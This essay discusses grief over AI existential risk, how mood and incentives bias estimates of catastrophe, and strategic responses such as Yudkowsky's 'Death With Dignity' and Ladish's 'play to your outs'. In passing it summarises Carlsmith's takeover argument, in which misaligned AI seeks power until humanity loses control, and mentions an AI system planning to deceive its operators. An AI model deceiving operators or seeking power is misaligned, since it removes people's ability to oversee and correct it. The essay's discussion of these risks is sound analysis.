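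Some readers questioned the comparison with terminal illness. One thought the essay would have to be very different for someone whose estimate was 20% or 50%, who could still be positive. This reader added that the number is subjective, so it is a mistake to live as if one knew it was right. Bloom answered that a person who thinks a vial of tasty liquid is 90% likely to be poison will act on that belief, even though it is subjective. That is a good reason to take one's own estimate seriously, but it does not show that 90% is right. Another reader found comparisons with cancer and poison odd and could not understand a figure above 80%, because AI has never killed everyone before and the estimate rests on neither physical law nor expert consensus. An oncologist, by contrast, can draw on the records of thousands of patients.

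### What people mourn

People who grieve over AI may be mourning different things. Some mourn their own future, the decades of work and friendship they had taken for granted. Parents mourn their children's future, which Bloom found worse than expecting to lose everything else. Others mourn humanity's future, including all the people who would never be born. Bloom can't console himself with the thought that what he cares about will outlast him. Transhumanists also mourn the transformed future that Bloom described at his wedding.

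These losses do not always come together. Suppose a researcher is 35 and her daughter is three:

| What happens | Her own ordinary lifespan | Her daughter's | Humanity's future | A life of thousands of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| AI kills everyone in fifty years | Mostly kept | Cut short | Lost | Lost |
| People survive, but AI is in control | Perhaps kept | Perhaps kept | No longer in human hands | Unknown |
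| Governments ban advanced AI for good | Kept | Kept | Kept | Probably out of reach |

A permanent ban on advanced AI would save a researcher's daughter but might still end the researcher's own hope of living for millennia. If the researcher gives catastrophe a 40% chance, an ordinary future 50% and a transformed one 10%, she has a 40% chance of losing an ordinary future and a 90% chance of losing the transformed one. She could be right to have nearly given up on living for millennia while still expecting at least an ordinary future.

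One of Bloom's readers doubted that the transformed future had ever been available. This reader had suffered months of panic attacks after first feeling, at 35, that he was going to die. He argued that the technology needed for very long lives could also wipe people out, and that if doom was always the likely result, the future they were grieving for "was only ever a mirage". Bloom replied that his own hope had been reasonable given what he knew at the time, when he thought there were many more years to solve the problem.

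Bloom can grieve even if the reader is right. A couple who learn that they cannot have children may mourn a son or daughter who never existed. *The dynamics of grief and melancholia* (2020) notes that Freud thought people could mourn a fatherland, freedom or an ideal as they mourn a person. In *Grief is a fire sale*, Young (2024) describes his own grief as mostly a loss of hope, because the past was already gone.

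### Arnold on letting go

In *Deliberate Grieving* (Arnold, 2022), Raymond Arnold, who has worked with Bloom on LessWrong, describes grieving as coming to terms with the fact that something important no longer exists, can't exist for now, or perhaps never existed. He considers it a skill that people can practise on small losses, such as a website design they wanted but their colleagues didn't.

His method starts when he notices that he is irritated or defensive because he is clinging to something. He then works out exactly what it is and whether it is still possible. Sometimes it is, and he keeps it. If it isn't, he often comes to see this clearly, cries and feels lighter.

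During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, he fell out with people in his quarantine group, and months later he was still waking up in tears about once a week. He realised that he wanted respected members of the community to interview everyone and decide who had been at fault. Hardly anyone was respected enough by all sides, and a proper inquiry would have taken more time than people could spare. While talking to a friend, he saw that he would never get this kind of justice, and he let the wish go.

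Larger losses took him much longer. When he tried to work out how to live with existential risk, he would think hard about it for a couple of weeks and then need a month or two away from the subject, much as Stroebe and Schut would expect. A private winter ceremony with friends removed about a third of the heaviness. He later thought his essay had oversold the method, since major griefs still seemed to take a long time. He still wanted to write a sequel about grieving in advance when the outcome is uncertain. His best examples therefore concern definite losses rather than uncertain ones such as human extinction.

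One of the losses described in *Things I've Grieved* (Arnold, 2024) comes from AI risk and has already happened. Once Arnold took the risk seriously, he had to give up the idea that he could live in a small, cute village, do small village things, and ignore the danger. That loss remains even if the catastrophe never comes. He warns readers against rushing to let go, because people who do can end up "subtly broken".

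### Whether early grief leads to giving up

Lindemann's case of the soldier shows the risk of grieving early. The soldier's wife treated his possible death as certain, and when he came home alive the marriage was over. A researcher with a p(doom) of 40% who mourns her daughter as if the girl were already lost has, by her own estimate, a 60% chance of being wrong, and may have spent the girl's childhood drawing away from her. She may also stop working on a problem she could have helped to solve.

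Bloom's essay gives this objection some support. He admits that nine-to-one odds feel to him like "that's what's happening", and that he is tempted to raise his p(doom) further because certainty would be easier to live with than doubt, and bad news would hurt less if he had no hope. He resists because he wants his estimate to be accurate, but a less careful person might raise theirs out of grief.

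Arnold replies that refusing to grieve does harm too. People who cling to something that no longer exists make bad plans, and everyone who works with them has to plan around the mistake. For example, the researcher may have spent four years on a method for making AI systems honest, only for it to fail on every new model. If she can't bear to lose it, she will keep applying for money to patch it, and her students will spend their own years on it. *The art of grieving well* (Valentine, 2015) describes denial, anger and bargaining as ways of keeping busy to stop a painful fact from sinking in, and one more round of patches could be a form of bargaining.

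Arnold also quotes a friend, Logan Strohl, who doubts that anybody who means to grieve gives up by accident, because grieving involves still valuing what they lost. The soldier's wife seems to be a counterexample, although she may never have set out to grieve. Both views rest only on examples, since nobody has measured whether AI safety researchers who mourn in advance work less or choose better projects.

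Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the researcher is mourning. Whatever her p(doom), her method has failed and her former confidence that her daughter would grow up is gone. She can mourn both without pretending to know the future. But her daughter is alive, and mourning her as dead would treat a probability as a fact. Rando made much the same distinction for the woman nursing her husband. Arnold concedes that it is often hard to tell when to grieve and when to keep fighting. The researcher could ask whether anything she might plausibly learn in the next year would restore what she has lost. If a good result could revive her method, it is too early to mourn it.

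When doctors found that Bloom's wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he would never think of something he had failed to try. Five years later she was well. Had he finished mourning her in the first month, he might have tried less. He has also kept working on AI risk, partly because giving up would feel worse. But people who grieved and then left the field have little reason to write a guide, so his example can't show how often early grief leads people to give up.

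## How mood can distort estimates of catastrophe

A high p(doom) can make a person miserable, and that misery may then raise her estimate further. Bloom suspects this in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, remarking that depression seems to make every prediction more pessimistic. A researcher may also lower her estimate without noticing, because she wants her employer to be harmless, her child to grow up and her own project to work. There is no record of past extinctions to check her estimate against, so either kind of error could last for years.

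### Fear, anger and a bad day

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a newspaper-style account of a death, then asked them to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. The account raised estimates for all the causes, by about as much for those unrelated to the story as for related ones. A story about a young man's troubles, with no death in it, had much the same effect, while a cheerful story lowered the estimates. By analogy, a researcher might give a higher p(doom) after a break-up, even without any news about AI. But the volunteers were guessing at figures they had probably never considered. A researcher who has given the same p(doom) many times has a ready answer, and her mood may change it less.

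Liking or disliking a technology can also link people's judgements of its risks and benefits, which should be separate. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned that a technology was very useful judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Those who learned that it was risky judged it less useful. The correlation was −0.74, with a wide margin of error (−0.92 to −0.30). *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes two larger studies that again found a strong negative link across three technologies. So a researcher who reads that AI may cure her father's illness might start to think AI is safer, even though a useful system can be as hard to control as a useless one.

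Different negative emotions can affect estimates of risk differently. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas angry people feel certain about what is happening and able to influence it. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of their chances in life, while angry people gave optimistic estimates, closer to those of happy people. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a similar result from a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether the investigators induced the emotion or people already felt it. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap.

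Later work gives the theory only partial support. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four 2001 studies with 780 Americans online, using methods they had committed to in advance. They had reasons to doubt the original results, because some had narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and one study had compared only people with extreme scores. They found the predicted pattern for estimates in general, for positive events and for ambiguous ones, but not for negative events or for people's willingness to gamble. Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, recommended the work after peer review, in which one reviewer called the replication partially successful.

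Extinction is both negative and ambiguous, and the prediction failed for negative events but held for ambiguous ones. Lu and colleagues also left out the study in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions, so their results can't show whether feelings change estimates or only accompany them. It would therefore be rash to tell a researcher who is furious with an AI company that her anger makes her underestimate the danger.

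### Reasons to prefer a high number

Bloom is tempted to raise his p(doom) so that bad news will hurt less. Psychologists have seen something similar in students waiting for exam results. In 1996 James Shepperd and colleagues asked students to predict their marks. The predictions were too optimistic a month before the exam, about right after the students had sat it, and too pessimistic just before they got their marks. The students had learned nothing new about their answers since the exam, so they were probably bracing for bad news.

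A researcher might brace for bad news by becoming more pessimistic in the days before a company releases a model. If her p(doom) rises from 30% to 40% before every release and drops back within the week, the rise reflects her anxiety. Bracing may not protect her. In 2009 Sarah Golub, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people who expected a bad outcome felt worse while they waited and no better once they knew the result.

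People who work on AI risk also have something to lose if the risk turns out to be small. A researcher who left a secure job against her parents' advice to prevent a catastrophe would have to admit that they were right. Her friendships, her standing among colleagues and her grant may also depend on the risk being large. She could protect these without lying, by reading reassuring papers with more suspicion than frightening ones.

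### Reasons to prefer a low number

Most research on biased prediction concerns people who are too optimistic. In a common experiment, volunteers estimate their chance of some misfortune, see the true average rate, and then estimate again. They often revise their estimates more when the true rate is lower than they guessed than when it is higher. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it. The first group showed the usual optimistic bias, while the second gave good and bad news more equal weight, which the investigators judged more rational. According to eLife's *Positive outlooks*, the bias had returned in people recruited in June 2022. Fear may therefore sometimes remove a distortion, and a researcher who takes bad news about AI more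 seriously after a shock is not necessarily overreacting.

Psychologists dispute whether the experiment measures optimism. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) found the same lopsided revisions for events that were neither good nor bad, so the method itself might be producing them. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot tried to replicate that result the following year and failed.

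The evidence that money and allegiance affect judgement is easier to interpret. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and offered a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge would award. One of each pair played the injured rider and the other played the driver. The riders' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when they learned their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed what they noticed as they read.

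An engineer who first studies the arguments about AI risk after joining an AI company is much like someone who learns her role before opening the file. Her salary and shares give her a reason to find the reassuring arguments convincing. But a low average p(doom) among employees would not prove that pay had changed their minds, because people who worry less are more willing to take such jobs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they were hired and again a year or so later.

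Safety researchers also have motives for optimism. A person who expects catastrophe can make it bearable by believing that her own project will prevent it. Bloom rejects this comfort, but new business owners are often similarly optimistic about their own firms. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg reported on 2,994 of them. 81% gave their own firm at least a seven in ten chance of success, and a third gave it ten out of ten. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs odds as good as seven in ten. The leader of an alignment project could ask what odds she would give it if a rival were running it.

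### What a group adds

Colleagues can strengthen a bias in either direction. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students for numerical guesses about geography and crime. Students who saw one another's answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group's guess became no more accurate. The questions had definite answers, and nobody's friendships depended on what they guessed. The pressure to agree is probably stronger in a group house where everyone expects doom, or at a company where nobody does.

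People can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose a researcher starts with a p(doom) of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and doubles the odds whenever she meets a thoughtful person who is very worried. After five such meetings her odds are 32 to 9, or 78%. If all five took their view from the same essay, she has in effect heard one opinion, and her odds should have risen only to 2 to 9, or 18%. An engineer who also starts at 10% might halve her odds for each of five calm colleagues and end up at about 0.3%. If all five had taken their view from the same manager, she should have stopped at about 5%.

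### A small shift at every step

Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on several steps all holding. Carlsmith's 2021 report has six: (1) people become able to build advanced AI that plans and acts; (2) they have strong incentives to build it; (3) systems that stay aligned are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people are still tempted to use; (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the six estimates to get the overall probability.

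If a researcher gives every step 80%, she ends up at about 26%:

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

On a gloomy day she might give each step 90%, and on a cheerful day 70%:

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53 and 0.7^6 ≈ 0.12

None of her answers has moved by more than ten percentage points, and she could defend any of them in conversation. Yet her p(doom) on the gloomy day is more than four times what it is on the cheerful one, because a mood can push all six answers the same way. Ordinary mistakes do less harm because some are too high and others too low. If she gives three steps 90% and the other three 70%, her p(doom) is 25%, almost what it was before.

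Carlsmith's figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Raising each by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering each by the same amount gives under 2%.

The structure of an argument can affect an estimate of catastrophe as much as the researcher's mood. Some pessimists think several things must go right for humanity to survive. If there are six and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of doom is 74%. A gloomy researcher who gives each one 70% puts doom at 88%, and a cheerful one who gives each 90% puts it at 47%. The cheerful researcher ends up nearly as worried as a gloomy one who instead multiplies the chances of the steps leading to disaster. The ten-point shift is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how far a bad mood moves an expert's answers to questions like these.

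### Whether depressed people see more clearly

A researcher might reply that her low mood lets her see what cheerful people miss, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. It goes back to 1979, when Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to choose whether to press a button and judge how much control this gave them over a green light. When the button did nothing, the depressed students tended to realise it, while the others thought they had some control.

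Pooled evidence has never shown that depressed people are much more realistic than others. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found that depressed people were slightly more realistic, by 0.07 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time. Both groups were too optimistic on average, the non-depressed more so. In studies that could check answers against an objective standard, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations.

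A much larger analysis, Yeung, Lam and Chan's *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (2026), suggests the opposite. It pooled 151 samples with 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. They did better on some tasks, especially judging their own control or working through something complicated, but worse on simple tasks, questions that were not about themselves, and interpreting ambiguous social situations. Severe clinical depression made distortion more likely. *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound*, an account in Asia Research News from one of the universities involved, presents low mood more favorably by emphasizing the tasks where it seemed to help.

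Estimating p(doom) resembles both kinds of task. The argument is complicated, which might favour a depressed researcher, but most of it concerns machines, companies and governments. She also has to judge whether an executive who promises to be careful means it, and people in low spirits seem worse at reading others.

The original experiment has not held up well either. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered study using a similar task with 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button. For some, the light came on a quarter or three quarters of the time whatever they did, while others had partial control over it (Neuroscience News, *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*). Depression made little difference to the students' judgements of their control. In the online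 group, the more depressed people overestimated their control, the reverse of the 1979 result, though the investigators thought anxiety might be responsible.

Even when depressed people judge their control correctly, they may not be showing insight. Someone who seldom presses the button rarely sees the light come on just afterwards, so she has fewer coincidences to mislead her. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* attributes part of the effect to this kind of passivity. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports that psychiatric patients with major depression underestimated their control when they had some. A person who always thinks she is powerless will judge correctly only when she has no control. A discouraged researcher who has stopped sending her work to officials will never overrate her influence on them, but she won't find out whether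 she could have had any.

Forecasts of real events are a closer comparison with p(doom). *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 372 adults with very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. Participants estimated the chance that each of 40 everyday events, half of them pleasant, would happen to them in the coming month, and later reported which ones had. The depressed group expected fewer pleasant events than occurred, while the other group expected too many. The depressed group was also less accurate about unpleasant events, though not consistently too pessimistic.

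The way the depressed participants revised their forecasts may matter more for AI researchers. They readily became more hopeful when something good happened, but by the third month they had often gone back to their old expectations. Their revisions to forecasts about unpleasant events tended to last. One possible reason, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception* mentions, is that depressed people dismiss good news that conflicts with what they expect. A depressed researcher might then lower her p(doom) after an encouraging alignment result and return to her old estimate within weeks, yet keep every increase. Her estimate would drift upwards even if good and bad news came in equal amounts.

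Predicting headaches and leisure trips is very different from predicting extinction. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review on LessWrong, discusses a study of forecasts that did not concern the forecasters' own lives. Depressed people's forecasts were further from how often such events usually happen, especially for rare events. The review finds no evidence for depressive realism on impersonal questions of fact, though its writer wonders whether the result applies only to sport.

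### When a motive counts against a belief

Valentine's 2022 essay "Here's the Exit" is the best-known psychological explanation of AI fear from inside the community. He addresses readers who feel terrified about AI and suggests that many are trying to escape an older pain in their bodies. In his account, thinking hard about something frightening keeps that pain out of awareness, and the stress becomes a kind of drug. He doesn't claim that AI is safe, but he thinks people in this state can't judge whether it is, and he advises them to stop thinking about it and let their bodies settle first. As a test, he proposes that if someone's body has mobilised for an emergency when nothing she does in the next few minutes will affect her survival, she is not seeing reality accurately.

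The test is good at identifying alarm that serves no purpose, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. A man waiting for a biopsy result may have cancer even though his pounding heart is no use to him, since he has nobody to fight or flee.

Some people who share the fear have had a similar suspicion about themselves. One wondered in an online discussion whether the fear was a shared mental illness, in a group whose members were obsessed with abstract prediction and had learned from unhappy childhoods to distrust anyone powerful. The same person added that the arguments still made sense, and that taking the risk seriously felt healthiest in moments of calm.

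The usual reply to such explanations is that a motive does not refute an argument. If Carlsmith's third step is wrong, a critic should be able to explain why aligned systems will be easy to build, and Carlsmith's childhood is irrelevant to that question. Pessimists can also dismiss critics who argue from motive in the same way, by attributing their confidence to denial or share options.

Motives do matter when a person relies on someone else's judgement, as nearly everyone does on this subject. Take a reader whose own p(doom) is 10%, and who hears that an expert is very worried. Suppose the expert would be worried with probability 90% if catastrophe were really coming, and 30% if it weren't. Her worry is then three times as likely in the first case, and the reader should move to 25%:

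odds of 1/9 × 0.9/0.3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%

Now suppose the expert is so anxious that she would be worried 80% of the time even if no catastrophe were coming. The reader should then raise their estimate only to about 11%. If Valentine is right about many of the pessimists, the number of worried people is weaker evidence than it looks, but their arguments are no better or worse than before. In practice, it is hard to separate the worry from the arguments, because a figure such as "40% for step three" is mostly a personal judgement.

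The psychological explanation fits some people, such as the content writer, who had long worried about other worst-case scenarios. But it doesn't fit Bengio, who had built his reputation on AI and had strong reasons to reject the argument that it could cause a catastrophe.

No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have linked AI safety researchers' p(doom) to their mood or personality, so claims that AI pessimists are just depressed, or that optimists are just in denial, are guesses. In the general public, Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions, were more afraid of AI. This is unsurprising, because neuroticism questionnaires partly measure fear. The researchers also did not ask participants for probabilities of extinction.

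### Checks for a forecaster

A researcher can find out how much her estimate depends on her mood. On the first of each month, whatever the news, she could write down her p(doom) for a fixed event and date, then rate her mood from 1 to 10. If her estimates over a year average 45% in bad months and 30% in good ones, and she can't trace the gap to anything she learned, a figure near 37% is a sensible compromise that doesn't require her to decide which mood makes her more accurate.

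*Beyond Valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) suggests that people who are aware of how they are thinking may be less swayed by emotion, but awareness alone is not a reliable safeguard. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days unless the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Much larger studies have since failed to find the effect.

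She can also estimate the probability of catastrophe one week by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, then do the same for survival another week without looking at her first answer. The two results should add up to 100%. If they come to 26% and 40%, about a third of the probability is missing, and she should find out which outcomes she left out.

A researcher who writes a short note explaining each change to her estimate is less likely to forget good news. If she lowered the estimate in March because a method for detecting deception worked on three models, she should not raise it again in May unless the method has failed or something else has gone wrong.

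Babcock's later experiments suggest a remedy for people with a stake in the answer. Warning the volunteers about bias did little, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case largely closed the gap between riders and drivers. A company employee could write out the best argument that her employer's work is dangerous, and a safety researcher could write out the best argument that her field is exaggerating. Each could also leave a dated estimate with a friend before taking the job. Groups can collect private estimates before anyone speaks and ask each person where theirs came from, so that five people who got their number from the same essay are counted as one source.

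She can use short-term forecasts to check whether she is too pessimistic. She could pick 20 unwelcome events that might happen within three months, such as a company delaying a promised safety report, and estimate the probability of each. If her average forecast is 70% and 11 of them happen, or 55%, she was 15 points too pessimistic. With only 20 independent events, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 points, so she would need about 100 before trusting the result. A good record on safety reports wouldn't prove that she is right about extinction, but being 15 points too pessimistic across 100 forecasts would be a reason to recheck all six steps.

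## What hopelessness does to the choice of strategy

A researcher who has rechecked her estimate may still conclude that humanity will probably not survive. If no project seems to change that outcome, she may choose badly what to work on, or stop choosing. Yudkowsky wrote "Death With Dignity" for people in this position. He posted it on 1 April 2022, which let readers who could not face the argument treat it as a joke, but he had been telling colleagues much the same for months.

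### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began by claiming that humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. He thought no existing line of research would work, including his own institute's. At best, somebody studying the inside of an AI system might warn managers that it could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers, unsure and with rivals close behind, would carry on.

He also argues that someone whose only goal is survival gets little encouragement from work that only slightly raises a tiny chance of it. She may give up, or keep going by persuading herself that a weak plan is good. Research on charity supports the first worry. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people to rate programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued a programme more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

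Yudkowsky's remedy is for researchers to aim to increase humanity's log odds of survival, rather than aim at survival itself. He calls any such increase dignity. Suppose a researcher develops a test that reveals that a company's AI system is dangerous, and the company ignores it. She has failed completely if her goal was survival, but has succeeded a little by Yudkowsky's measure, because the company would have listened in a slightly luckier world. Yudkowsky rejects the reading of "dignity" as a patient's acceptance of death, since acceptance would not improve the odds.

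*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky chose to change the goal to raising the log odds of survival. A discouraged person could instead try to stop being bothered by poor odds, but few people manage that. She could also convince herself that her project will probably work, but beliefs are connected, so one false belief tends to produce others. If she convinces herself that her method makes AI systems honest, she may also conclude that companies can safely build bigger ones. A new goal can distort her decisions too, though probably less, because anything that raises the log odds of survival also raises the chance of survival.

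Nobody has tested whether the new goal motivates people better than the old one. The post distressed some readers, but at least one said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

### What a doubling is worth

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom. If p is the chance of survival, then

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds, so each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one bit, but the effect on the chance of survival depends on the starting point. At 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them to 2 to 99 raises the chance by about one percentage point, to 1.98% (2/101). At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the chance by nearly 17 points, to 66.7%.

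Small improvements differ even more. With natural logarithms, the slope of the chance of survival against the log odds is p(1 − p):

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

The slope is about 25 times as steep at 50% as at 1%. Yudkowsky says he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely. By 2022 he thought the slope had flattened, and he was taking some time off.

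Separate contributions build on one another. Seven doublings of the odds raise a 1% chance of survival to about 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and finally 56%. The first doubling looks almost worthless, but without the first six, the seventh would have added less than one percentage point. Yudkowsky accepts that enough dignity could add up to survival, but he warns readers not to count on it because he expects only a handful of projects to contribute anything, and more bad news to follow.

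As one reader told Mahajan, even a tiny effect is worth aiming for, and it saves more lives where the slope is steeper. A career that raises the odds of survival by a hundredth of a percent saves about 7,900 lives on average if the chance of survival is 1%, and 200,000 if it is 50%:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0099 × 0.0001 ≈ 7,900

8,000,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 200,000

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* makes a similar argument without inventing a new goal. Expected utility (EU) is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely they are. Saving humanity would also save everything its descendants might achieve, so the essay estimates that trying hard is worth, on average, about as much as saving a whole planet's civilisation, even if doom is likely. It compares worrying about doom that nobody can change to worrying about money already spent, and advises readers to feel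 the distress and then choose as they normally would. Only people who can't do this need the goal of "dignity", and Yudkowsky was writing for them.

### Plans that need good luck

Yudkowsky warns that a discouraged person may pick a hopeful assumption and plan as if it were true. She reasons that if it is false everyone will die anyway, so she loses nothing by relying on it. A researcher might assume that companies will slow down, then that the first dangerous system will be easy to inspect, and then that good behaviour in weak systems will carry over to strong ones. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

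0.3^3 = 0.027

Her plan now fits only 2.7% of possible futures. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of reasoning could justify at most one such assumption in a lifetime, and that the people who use it rarely count how many they have made.

It can still make sense to concentrate on the futures where effort counts most. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is very hard and humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a 20% chance that it is easier and humanity has a 50% chance. If she could double the odds in either case, she would add 0.98 points in the hard case and 16.7 in the easier one. After weighting by how likely each case is, she gets

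0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.8 and 0.2 × 16.7 ≈ 3.3

About four fifths of the benefit comes from the less likely case, so she has good reason to choose a project that suits it. She goes wrong if she forgets the 20% and treats the easier case as fact, for example by assuring a company that its next model is safe.

In 2022 a MIRI employee distinguished two kinds of long shot. Some projects will probably fail but would help in the world as it most likely is. Others will probably work as research but would help only if several hopeful assumptions were true. Suppose a project of the first kind has a 5% chance of working. One of the second kind has a 50% chance but needs all three of the assumptions above, so its chance of being any use is

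0.5 × 0.027 ≈ 1.4%

A grant-maker who asked only whether the experiments were likely to work would fund the wrong project.

Yudkowsky goes further and claims that in a field this new, a plan that seems 40% likely to work will almost certainly fail. He compares alignment to building rockets, where surprises usually make things worse. But nobody has a record of past alignment plans to check this against, and a researcher who took him literally would have no way to choose between plausible plans.

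### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who later founded Palisade Research, shared Yudkowsky's aim but disliked his slogan. His reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), takes its name from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would let a losing player win if she drew it. A player who plays to her outs knows she will probably lose, but she stops trying to limit her losses and plans for the draw that could win her the game.

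Suppose she has 40 cards left in her deck, two of which would win the game. If she will lose after one more draw, her chance is 5%. A move that holds off her opponent for an extra turn gives her a second draw and nearly doubles that:

1 − (38/40 × 37/39) ≈ 0.099

A treaty that delayed advanced AI could be worth having even if nobody yet knew how to align it, because researchers would have more time to find out.

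Ladish said that his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He found "dying with dignity" depressing because it made him think of terminally ill patients ending their lives, whereas a player looking for her outs is alert and still trying to win. He was confident that thinking in terms of outs worked better for him, but much less sure that it would help other people.

Several readers objected that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. A researcher who has thought of two outs may ruin a third she has never heard of. For instance, she might leak a company's confidential safety results to try to force a pause, and end the cooperation that someone else's plan depended on. Another reader imagined 100 people playing to different outs and getting in one another's way. Ladish admitted that he knew of no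 outs himself. He thought people should spend much of their time looking for them, such as by finding talented researchers or policies that would buy time.

### Where the advice differs

Yudkowsky and Ladish give the same advice to a researcher who knows how each option would change the chance of survival, because the option that raises the chance most also raises the log odds most. Their slogans matter when she can't tell which option that is. One reader defended "dignity" by arguing that people can sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to have a 0% chance. That helps only if the plan that feels more dignified also improves the odds more. Signing a solemn open letter may feel more dignified than spending a year on the wording of a government purchasing rule, but the rule may do more good.

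Log odds can also mislead someone who averages them. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. Plan A is certain to raise it to 2%, while Plan B has a 10% chance of raising it to 15% and otherwise does nothing.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of survival | 2% | 2.4% |
| Average gain in bits | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Plan A earns more dignity on average, but Plan B is better if only survival counts. The researcher can avoid choosing Plan A by mistake by working out the overall chance of survival under each plan before converting it to log odds. Someone who thinks of dignity as points to collect may be too cautious, and someone who always looks for outs may be too willing to gamble.

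Plain expected value leads to different choices when other things matter besides survival. A researcher who uses it can count the patients she would help if she retrained as a doctor, or the time she would have with her daughter. These may outweigh her effect on humanity's chances of survival if that effect is small enough.

Someone who works hardest when effort would most improve the odds of survival will differ from the others mainly in timing. She would save money and energy for a period when, say, governments are negotiating a treaty and the odds look close to even. The danger is that a discouraged person will keep thinking that period has not arrived.

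### What discouraged people did

MIRI's change of plan is the best documented. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because he believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better approach, and in 2022 a colleague described Soares and Yudkowsky as discouraged.

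At the start of 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public argument would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to stop it later. It had grown even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, but outsiders had been more willing to listen than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky in Time had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader had opened a US Senate forum by asking the participants for their p(doom). Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

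One MIRI researcher dissented on record, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength and that regulators and company leaders lacked good technical arguments. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. MIRI continued some research alongside its political work.

Other people turned to advocacy on their own, like the campaigner for a pause who made herself hand out leaflets. Some favour plans that are less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those people. One critic replied that this would take many decades, and very dangerous AI might be only a few years away. Another feared that even the kindest person could destroy everyone by accident if copied and made vastly more powerful.

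If the first critic is right, the plan depends on a halt. If there is a 10% chance of a halt that lasts long enough, and a 30% chance that enhancement then works, the plan has a 3% chance overall. Somebody who supports the plan therefore has a reason to campaign for the halt as well.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a smaller long shot: running for office in a small district, moving on to bigger ones after a win, and dropping the idea after four months if it went nowhere. Yudkowsky had just said that he was more cheerful about desperate plans that do no damage when they fail, and if this one failed, it would waste little more than a few months.

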